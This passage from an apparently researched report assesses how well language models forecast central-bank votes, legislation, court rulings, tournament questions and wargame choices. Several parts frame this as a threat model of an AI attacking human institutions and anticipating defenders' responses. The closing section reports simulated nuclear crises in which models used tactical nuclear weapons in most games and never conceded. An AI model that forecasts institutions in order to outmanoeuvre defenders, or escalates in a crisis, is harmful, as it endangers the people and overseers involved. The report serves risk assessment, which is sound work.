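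That comparison does not account for how much easier the later meetings were to predict. The Fed held the rate at 16 of the 22 and lowered it by a total of 175 basis points at the other six. A rule of "no change" would have been off by 8.0 basis points on average, less than the simulation's error. Before the cutoff, the same rule would have been off by about 13. The simulation's error was more than a third smaller than the rule's at meetings GPT-4o could have read about, and slightly larger at meetings it could not have read about. The simulation predicted the direction correctly at 18 of the 23 meetings since September 2023, compared with 17 for "no change".

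The later period has only six cuts, so this could be bad luck. Or hindsight may have helped with the earlier meetings in a less obvious way than recall. A model trained on accounts of how the 2008 financial crisis turned out may give the first signs of trouble more weight than people did at the time.

Repeated revision of the simulation is another concern. In slides from March 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair reported that it got the direction right at 77.2% of 215 meetings. In July they reported 90.8% on almost the same set. The revisions may have made the simulation better at predicting the Fed in general, or only at predicting these meetings.

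Forecasts recorded in advance avoid both problems, but there are few so far. In April 2026 the team predicted a rate of 3.50% for that month's meeting and 3.75% for June, which counted as a cut and a hike. The Fed instead held its target range at 3.50% to 3.75% both times, so each forecast was wrong but matched one end of the range. A corrected version of the simulation classified both meetings correctly, but only after the decisions had been made.

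For July, the team's forecast of 3.58% correctly implied another hold. Investors also expected one, with market prices implying only about a one-in-three chance of a hike, according to the meeting's minutes (Federal Reserve, 2026). The vote was nine to three, and PCBB's *FOMC* (2026) reports that Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan dissented in favor of raising the rate. The simulation had marked Hammack and Logan as favoring higher rates. But in runs based on data from March, the simulated Kashkari was among the most frequent dissenters because he wanted cuts. Inflation had risen since March and Kashkari may have changed his mind, but the case shows that a forecast of a committee's decision can be right even when a forecast of one member's position is badly wrong.

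A harder test gave a much weaker result. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) used 60 Fed meetings, excluding any where the decision matched the one before or after it. Seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, with different leanings on interest rates, debated each decision. Their predictions were right 31 times, while always predicting a hold would have been right 30 times. They never predicted a cut when the Fed raised rates or a hike when it cut them, so the data did inform their predictions to some extent. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and it was given much less information than the members in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation.

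### What the simulation leaves out

When Kazinnik and Sinclair presented an earlier version at the European Central Bank, Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the bank, pointed out in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that the simulation was much less accurate when it ran without correction. In the main test, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset it to the Fed's real position before every meeting, but in this one each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting, so errors built up over 25 years.

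Holm-Hadulla also objected that the paper's voting model treats the decision as a single number. Besides setting a rate, central banks decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. When members vote on a single number, the median member's choice can normally beat any other, but when they vote on several issues at once, there may be no option that beats all the others.

Suppose three councillors are choosing between a plain $8 road charge, an $8 charge with exemptions for traders, and a $5 charge. The first councillor ranks them in that order. The second prefers the exemptions, then the $5 charge, then the plain $8 charge. The third prefers the $5 charge, then the plain $8 charge, then the exemptions. If they vote on two options at a time, the plain $8 charge beats the exemptions, the exemptions beat the $5 charge, and the $5 charge beats the plain $8 charge, each by two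 votes to one. The result depends on the order of the votes, so a forecaster who knows every councillor's preferences would still need to know who controls the agenda.

His other objection was that all the simulated members received the same information, whereas real policymakers read different newspapers and hear from different people.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the simulation to test what would change the Fed's decisions. When a president secretly pressed the chair for a rate one percentage point lower, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate didn't change. When the president made the same demand in public, the rate fell by about 10 basis points. Replacing Jerome Powell as chair with Kevin Warsh moved the rate by only about 2 basis points. Changing the other members had a far larger effect. In an imagined slump with high inflation, the rate ended the year 168 basis points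 higher when four members were replaced by past supporters of high rates than when they were replaced by past supporters of low rates.

The backtest does not validate these results. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) explain in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody can check a simulated alternative against what would have happened, because the alternative never took place. They also warn that a simulation that helps a city plan an evacuation could help someone else cause as much disruption as possible.

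### Matching the market

Market prices are a much tougher baseline for Fed decisions than "no change". Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the Fed makes a particular decision, and the prices imply a probability for each outcome. According to Fortune's *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, economists Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright found that traders on the prediction market Kalshi favored the correct outcome the day before every meeting from 2022 to mid-2025. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee misclassified the decisions at seven of the 36 meetings from 2022 to June 2026.

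The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of Fed decisions from November 2024 onward with those of the market and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the test, which included controls to stop the AI from using later information. The AI did about as well as the market.

It did so largely by using market expectations. According to its own explanation, its forecast for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers. This is a sensible way to forecast and requires no change to a model's weights, but it shows little about whether the system could predict the decisions of a committee when nobody bets on them.

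The superforecasters did better than the market. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed did cut rates, but one success is weak evidence of good judgment, because a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score if it is right and the worst possible score if it is wrong.

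The superforecasters' longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared them with Polymarket, a prediction market, on 25 meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket (lower is better). Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, and the company also chose which parts of the Financial Times analysis to quote. Wider forecasting tournaments, covered in the next section, provide more independent comparisons.

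### Will an AI law pass, and who will react?

Fed decisions come on schedule and have three main outcomes. Lawmaking is less regular, and the people affected by new laws may comply, sue or lobby for changes. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy measures on AI to test whether models could predict if a measure would pass, which of 34 types of actor it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each one.

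They scored predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of successful and failed measures that a model predicts correctly. In congressional records covering 2015 onward, Le and colleagues found 558 bills related to AI, of which 14 had become law. Predicting that every bill would fail would be right about 97% of the time but would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

A model that saw only the measure scored 0.80, and adding a list of relevant earlier events raised its score to 0.89. A rule that looked only at the jurisdiction, such as whether a measure came from the US Congress, scored 0.86. The model therefore needed the earlier events to beat a rule that ignored the measure's content, and even then it was only slightly ahead.

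Leakage is difficult to rule out here. The main model was a version of GPT-3.5 with training data up to September 2021, and the test measures date from 2024 onward. That gap guards against leakage, but the model is very old, and a current one would probably do better. Newer models' training data may include the outcomes, and recent failures are scarce because a bill counts as failed only when the legislature's term ends, which can take two years. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough for a leakage-free test, so they left that test out of their main results. They have recorded 68 predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

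On the questions about affected actors, one model predicting the effects on all actors together did better than separate agents playing one actor each. The joint prediction scored 0.77 out of 1 on whether a measure would help or harm an actor, and the separate agents scored 0.65, which rose to 0.70 after they exchanged three rounds of messages. On identifying who would be affected, the joint prediction scored 0.39 and the separate agents 0.28. A typical measure affected about five of the 34 types of actor, but agents asked only about themselves predicted far too often that they would be affected. Separate agents also miss connections between actors, such as when a limit on large platforms harms the platforms and benefits consumers.

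In Le and colleagues' simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, ten agents sent 270 messages trying to persuade one another, and none changed its position. When 13 agents could make deals instead, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. After the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A forecaster who saw only one of these two coalition runs could draw a confident conclusion about diplomacy, even though the result was mainly an effect of the instructions.

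Records of actors' past actions were more useful than elaborate descriptions of the actors. Further training on such records raised a small model's score for identifying affected actors to 0.62, compared with 0.43 for a larger model given examples in its prompt.

The simulated actors also chose from 15 possible actions, including complying, suing, lobbying and enforcing the law, but the headline results do not score these choices. A high score for predicting who is helped or harmed shows that a model can predict that an export ban will hurt chipmakers. It does not show that the model can predict whether they will sue, redesign their chips or ask for an exemption. Those actions would matter most to someone trying to anticipate a regulator or a company.

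In one simulation, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed that the two companies jointly supply computing power to a US research program. This was plausible and partly right, since both companies did contribute, but they made separate commitments to a federal program, as did four other companies.

### Courts, legislatures and regulators

The US Supreme Court is a convenient test because every case poses a defined question and the justices' votes are public. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on 15 years of material from the Court and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 74% of the individual votes and 82% of the case outcomes. The Court usually overturns around two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting reversal would probably have been noticeably less accurate. But with about 60 argued cases in a term, the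 82% has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

Ordinary chat models have been less clearly successful. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the following term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated their performance. The Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, which can easily inflate such measures.

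Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that AI foreseeing the Supreme Court's rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*.

In legislatures, researchers have mostly tried to predict how members will vote. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), Kreutner and colleagues had language models vote as individual members. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gives their score as 0.793 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding each type of vote and avoiding false alarms, which is good for models that had seen no examples of earlier votes. But members of the European Parliament usually vote with their political group, so a harder test would be to beat simply assuming that everyone follows the group's line, or to predict the line itself.

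Predicting votes also leaves out the stage at which most proposals fail. Legislative leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and few of the 558 AI bills did. A model that predicted every recorded vote correctly could still fail to predict whether a bill will become law.

The evidence is thinnest on enforcement by regulators. There seems to be no public test of whether language models can predict which company a regulator will investigate, how quickly it will act or what penalty it will seek. Such a test would be hard to build because agencies publish the cases they bring but rarely the complaints they set aside. If an agency receives 200 complaints and opens ten cases, a model that always predicts action would get a perfect score on a test made from those ten, although it would be wrong about the other 190 complaints.

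A further difficulty is predicting when an institution will act. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran their simulation only for dates on which the Fed's committee met, including emergency meetings, so they didn't test whether it could predict that an emergency meeting would happen. A regulator that heard of an attack by an AI would have no meeting scheduled and would first have to decide whether to act at all.

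## Do models forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the coming weeks and months. In mid-2025 they were still far behind. No test has shown them to be clearly ahead. Many of the test questions concern prices, temperatures and other measurements that don't depend on any one person's decision.

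### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tests usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, because a forecast such as a 65% chance that the road charge will start by June 1 can't be simply right or wrong. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
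|---|---|---|---|
| Will the council approve the charge by March 1? | 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the charge be in force by June 1? | 0.65 | No (0) | 0.42 |
| Will the mayor resign by June 1? | 0.20 | No (0) | 0.04 |

This forecaster's Brier score is about 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Because the score squares the gap, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), while a forecast of 100% will average 0.30. Nobody can do better than 0.21 on average for such events without information that moves the chance closer to 0 or 1.

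Some tests convert the Brier score to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that higher is better. The forecaster above would score about 60, someone who always answered 50% would score 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

### Questions nobody can answer yet

Several research teams claimed earlier that their systems matched top forecasters, but they mostly tested on questions whose answers were already known, so the answers could have leaked to the models. In a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) distrusts those claims and notes that one of the results did not hold up on a different set of questions. The two main tests now use only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

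ForecastBench comes from a research institute headed by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the word "superforecaster". According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. A typical one asks whether a number will be higher in 30 days than it is now. The other half, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. For these, the organizers also show forecasters the market price, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

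FutureEval is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. Metaculus staff write the questions by hand. In spring 2026, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered 99 of them. Metaculus gave the professionals three days for each question and let them read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the professionals had said.

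Metaculus then compares two teams. The professionals' team uses all ten of them, and the bots' team uses the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is its middle value. The bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If a strike takes place, and the bots had said 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. An average of 0 means the teams did equally well.

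### From far behind to level

The bots' average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the professionals gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% probability, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 49.9%.

The bots showed no sign of progress relative to the professionals until 2026, scoring −11.3, −8.9 and −17.7 in the three earlier seasons. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. But about 100 questions are too few to establish that the teams are exactly equal. In spring, plausible values ranged from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2.

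The best individual people also still have an edge over the best individual bots. Professionals took nine of the top ten places on a combined ranking in spring and six in summer, including the first four. These rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, because they compare many forecasters at once.

Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In May, the institute had found that AI matched superforecasters on questions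 about data series.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", since it can mean the test is too small to detect a difference. The evidence of a gap was very weak for Cassi (a p-value of 0.41) but somewhat stronger for the xAI and Google systems (0.14 to 0.16). The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and standard language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that 68.9 is far from omniscience. A forecaster who always gave 68.9% to the outcome that then occurred would get this score.

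The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, has had the most publicity. Anyone can enter, including bots, but bots aren't eligible for prizes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

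The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval's team comparison because fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and a contest with hundreds of entrants tends to reward bold forecasts that happened to be right. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the outcome.

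### What searching and combining add

Most of the top systems in these rankings are general-purpose models inside a program that directs their research. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

Models forecast much better when they can search for information. In one live test that Metaculus cites, removing a system's search tools made its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, 3.6 times as high. Searching repeatedly, with each query building on the last result, worked better than searching once. The bots' choice of search engine made no consistent difference.

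Much of the benefit comes from reading things that people would find too tedious. De Neufville says Preseen's bot interpreted election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn the Pope's travel plans. He used to think AI's poor judgment would hold it back, but now suspects people rely on judgment partly because they lack time for analysis. He says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

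Search also partly makes up for outdated training data. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data became outdated. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. This matters for frozen models because their training data is never updated.

When models disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than the models do on average. Suppose one model gives the road charge a 60% chance of starting on time and another gives it 90%. If it starts on time, their squared gaps are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while a combined forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the two models average 0.585 and the combined forecast scores 0.5625. The combined forecast is better by 0.0225 either way, and its advantage grows as the models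 disagree more. This is why some bot makers include a model that tends to disagree with the others.

Adding weak forecasters eventually makes a combined forecast worse, and it can end up worse than the best single model's. In spring, the top FutureEval bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

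A third step corrects consistent errors in a system's probabilities. If events that a bot rates at 90% happen only 80% of the time, a formula fitted to its past forecasts can lower similar forecasts later. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but fairly reliable gain.

In the fall 2025 tournament, programs of this kind scored 5 to 11 points higher than the same model with a simple prompt. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good program is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. In SimBench, by contrast, longer reasoning made almost no difference to predictions of survey answers. Forecasting an event may involve more steps that a model can work through explicitly.

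None of these methods changes a model's weights, so a frozen model can use them all if it can search, run several times and keep a record of its past forecasts. They are also cheap. Alexander asked a commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters for the same question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The system's estimate was 7%. A second system's was 8.8% and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%, but nobody will know for years which was right.

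### How fair is the comparison with people?

The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Since then, successively newer AI models have been answering different questions. To compare the two groups, the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores, but it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

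Good Judgment objects that the July 2024 exercise also left out much of what makes superforecasters good. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable.

Dominus checked whether the comparison was unfair because the 2024 questions were unusually easy or hard for forecasters to beat the market on. Reweighting those questions to match the mix that the AI systems faced barely changed the superforecasters' average advantage over the market, which went from 0.0173 to 0.0179 Brier points. However, the reweighting can't correct for the superforecasters not working in teams.

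FutureEval answers both complaints better, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots at about the same time and could talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that professionals had won every season by a large margin, but the spring and summer results no longer support that. Good Judgment's remaining objection is that FutureEval's questions are all short-term, so they don't show how well bots would forecast several years ahead.

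The professionals may also have had help from AI. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. To the extent that Metaculus's professionals do the same, the bots have matched forecasters who use AI, which is harder than matching unaided ones.

### The market price in the prompt

A more serious objection is that a model can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price, which is included in the prompt and is already a good forecast. In the institute's own earlier analysis, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

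In August 2026, Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price helped forecasters. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions both with and without the price. The table compares these models' typical scores on market questions with those of other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
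| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The basic models did barely better than guessing the same probability every time when they weren't shown the price, and would have done better by copying the price when they were. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate.

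Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Each one's advantage would be hard to explain by chance if considered separately, which Dominus argues is fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them. Both scores therefore depend heavily on the market, and the objection is not evidence that the machine had an unfair advantage over the people. Copying the price would account for 20.9 of the 26.6 points by which Cassi's system beats constant guessing.

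The score of 51.5 without the price comes from ForecastBench's basic models, which also have no access to news. Cassi's system searches for news, but Dominus had no results for it without the price, so that score is unknown. It would probably be well above 51.5, given how much search helps elsewhere.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* makes a similar comparison between a program that uses search and a baseline with no language model. The baseline copied the market price or, for data series, used the historical frequency. On 400 ForecastBench questions from fall 2025, the program scored 73.3 and the baseline scored 69.9. Most of the program's lead came from the data series. On market questions it was ahead by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the systems from Cassi and xAI were not clearly better than the baseline overall.

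Success on ForecastBench's market questions is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can forecast events nobody is betting on. The same is true of the system that matched the market on interest rates. FutureEval's questions don't include market odds, although a bot with web access could look them up for any question that a market also covers.

### Will AI stop at the human level?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They added that this applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. Alexander quotes the passage.

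Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If the information available before an election leaves the favorite with a 70% chance, the best possible average Brier score is 0.21, however intelligent the forecaster. They believe that trained people are already close to this limit in geopolitics, whereas in chess people were nowhere near it.

So far the prediction has held. Bots have caught up with a team of professionals but not meaningfully outperformed one. In spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. People may also do relatively well on geopolitics. Alexander's overall impression in July was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better in everything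 else.

If people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' progress should flatten at about the present level; otherwise, the bots should pull ahead within a year or two. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is too small to show which is happening.

Some evidence suggests that people have not reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo. Trained forecasters might gain less, but if they gained anything, their unaided forecasts must have missed something knowable. It is also unlikely that a bot reading election returns in Amharic and a professional relying on experience have both reached exactly the same limit, because their methods are so different. Each probably misses things that the other finds, and a combination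 would probably beat both.

An AI attacking human institutions may gain little from forecasting better than the best people rather than just as well. Few attackers have ever had a team of superforecasters, and none has been able to get one to answer a thousand questions in an afternoon.

### How many questions turn on a decision?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series. Many of these series depend on human behavior, but only in the aggregate. A share price, for example, reflects the decisions of thousands of traders, and predicting it is different from predicting what one trader will do.

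Many questions in the other half are about decisions, but neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus reports how many. The share of ForecastBench questions that depend on a deliberate choice is therefore below 50%, and probably well below. Good Judgment notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. According to Dominus, half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them almost settled.

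In FutureEval, 31% of the spring questions asked for a number. Of five example questions that Metaculus gives, three concern Tesla's deliveries, the price of gasoline and the global temperature. The other two concern decisions about whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 15 and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1. Five examples are too few to estimate what share of all the questions concern decisions. A bot could match the professionals overall while being better at forecasting gasoline prices and worse at forecasting decisions, and it would take separate scores for the two kinds of question to show this.

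These tests also leave out conditional questions, which matter when someone is choosing what to do. For example, a council might ask how likely traders are to sue if it raises the road charge to $12. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

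Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the council about the effect of its decision. The council might raise the charge only when the traders have already lost interest in fighting it. Lawsuits would then rarely follow an increase, even though raising the charge makes a lawsuit more likely. To learn the effect of an increase, the council needs to know what the same traders would do with and without it, but in real life it can observe only one of these. The institute plans to study the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. An attacker choosing between two plans would need to forecast how the same defenders would respond to each.

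Models are also weak at forecasting unprecedented events. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. This is only one case, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Metaculus tells models in its standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions end in "no", but it would be much less useful in the first hours of an attack by an AI, when responders would have no status quo to return to.

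## When models play leaders in a crisis, do they act as people do?

Language models playing leaders in a crisis exercise make some of the same choices as human players, but their behavior depends heavily on the design of the exercise. In a comparison from March 2026, the best model picked the same action as the human players in just over half of first-round decisions and a third of second-round ones. The human players were students, and there is much less evidence about leaders in real crises.

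### How a crisis simulation works

A crisis simulation, or wargame, gives players a role, a briefing and a list of possible actions. The players choose, the organizers announce what happened, and the players choose again. Suppose truck drivers block the city center in protest at the road charge. Someone playing the mayor might choose between negotiating, suspending the charge, towing the trucks and waiting. In the second round she learns that the blockade has held up an ambulance, and chooses again. Researchers can put a language model in her place by giving it the same briefing and list of actions.

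A model can sound like a leader without choosing as that leader would. The line "I will not be bullied, but my door is open" might convince someone who knows the mayor's speeches well, whether the model then has her suspend the charge or tow the trucks. To test whether the model can predict her decision, a researcher has to compare its choice with hers, or at least with the choices of people who received the same briefing.

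### Experts and models in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The players advised the US president in a fictional standoff between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they recommended when the ships could fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players recommended a response. For each simulated game, one model wrote a whole team's discussion and then the team's choices.

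GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. A match means that the model and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose an action, which is a loose standard with so few teams. For an action that half the teams chose, a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points would have counted as a match. The oldest model had the most matches, so this test provides no evidence that more capable models imitate experts better.

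The models were closer to the experts in how they responded to changes in the scenario. The organizers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China was trying to escalate. Only China's behavior affected the experts' choices, and the same was true for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training.

The models were more cautious than the experts on some choices and less cautious on others. All three were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Of the expert teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65% became aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% of GPT-4's teams and about 85% of the other two models' teams. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is small enough to be due to chance.

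The simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. A model that responds so little to who the players are cannot predict how one government would differ from another.

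The method may be part of the problem. In the wargame, a single model wrote the whole conversation. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Federal Reserve also used GPT-4o but had each member state a view separately, and replacing members did change the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues also expected more capable models to produce better discussions, and GPT-4's discussions were already better than GPT-3.5's.

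### Newer models and student players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on four exercises that instructors had designed for American graduate students. Three concerned tensions between governments over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organization. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

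| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

With three to six options, random guessing would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The four best models clearly beat that in the first round, but none of them clearly did in the second.

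Solopova and colleagues interpret the drop in agreement as models and people diverging as a crisis develops, but two features of the study's design could explain it more simply. First, the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The models were prompted to answer both rounds at once, so they chose their second actions without knowing what the first had led to. A fairer test would give the models the same results the students heard. Second, the wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round. It seems to account for 18 of the 63 first-round decisions and none of the second-round ones, so agreement could have fallen in the second round because those decisions were missing.

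The percentages are also hard to interpret without a noise ceiling. If a second group of students playing Japan would have agreed with the first group only 55% of the time, Gemini's 54% would be close to the best possible score. The prompt also told each model to act as an analyst making decisions for all the countries, not to predict the students' choices. A model might do better if asked to predict them.

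The models' explanations may point to a more lasting weakness. About a third focused mainly on stability and avoiding escalation, and few used openly adversarial reasoning. This fits the evidence that assistant training makes simulated characters too agreeable. A model that explains decisions this way may have trouble predicting the actions of a leader who wants to humiliate a rival. Agreement with the students was lowest in the Arctic exercise, where the United States and Europe were in dispute over Greenland.

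### Nuclear crises without human players

The most dramatic results come from simulations in which models play every side. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Occasionally, a random accident made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

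At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

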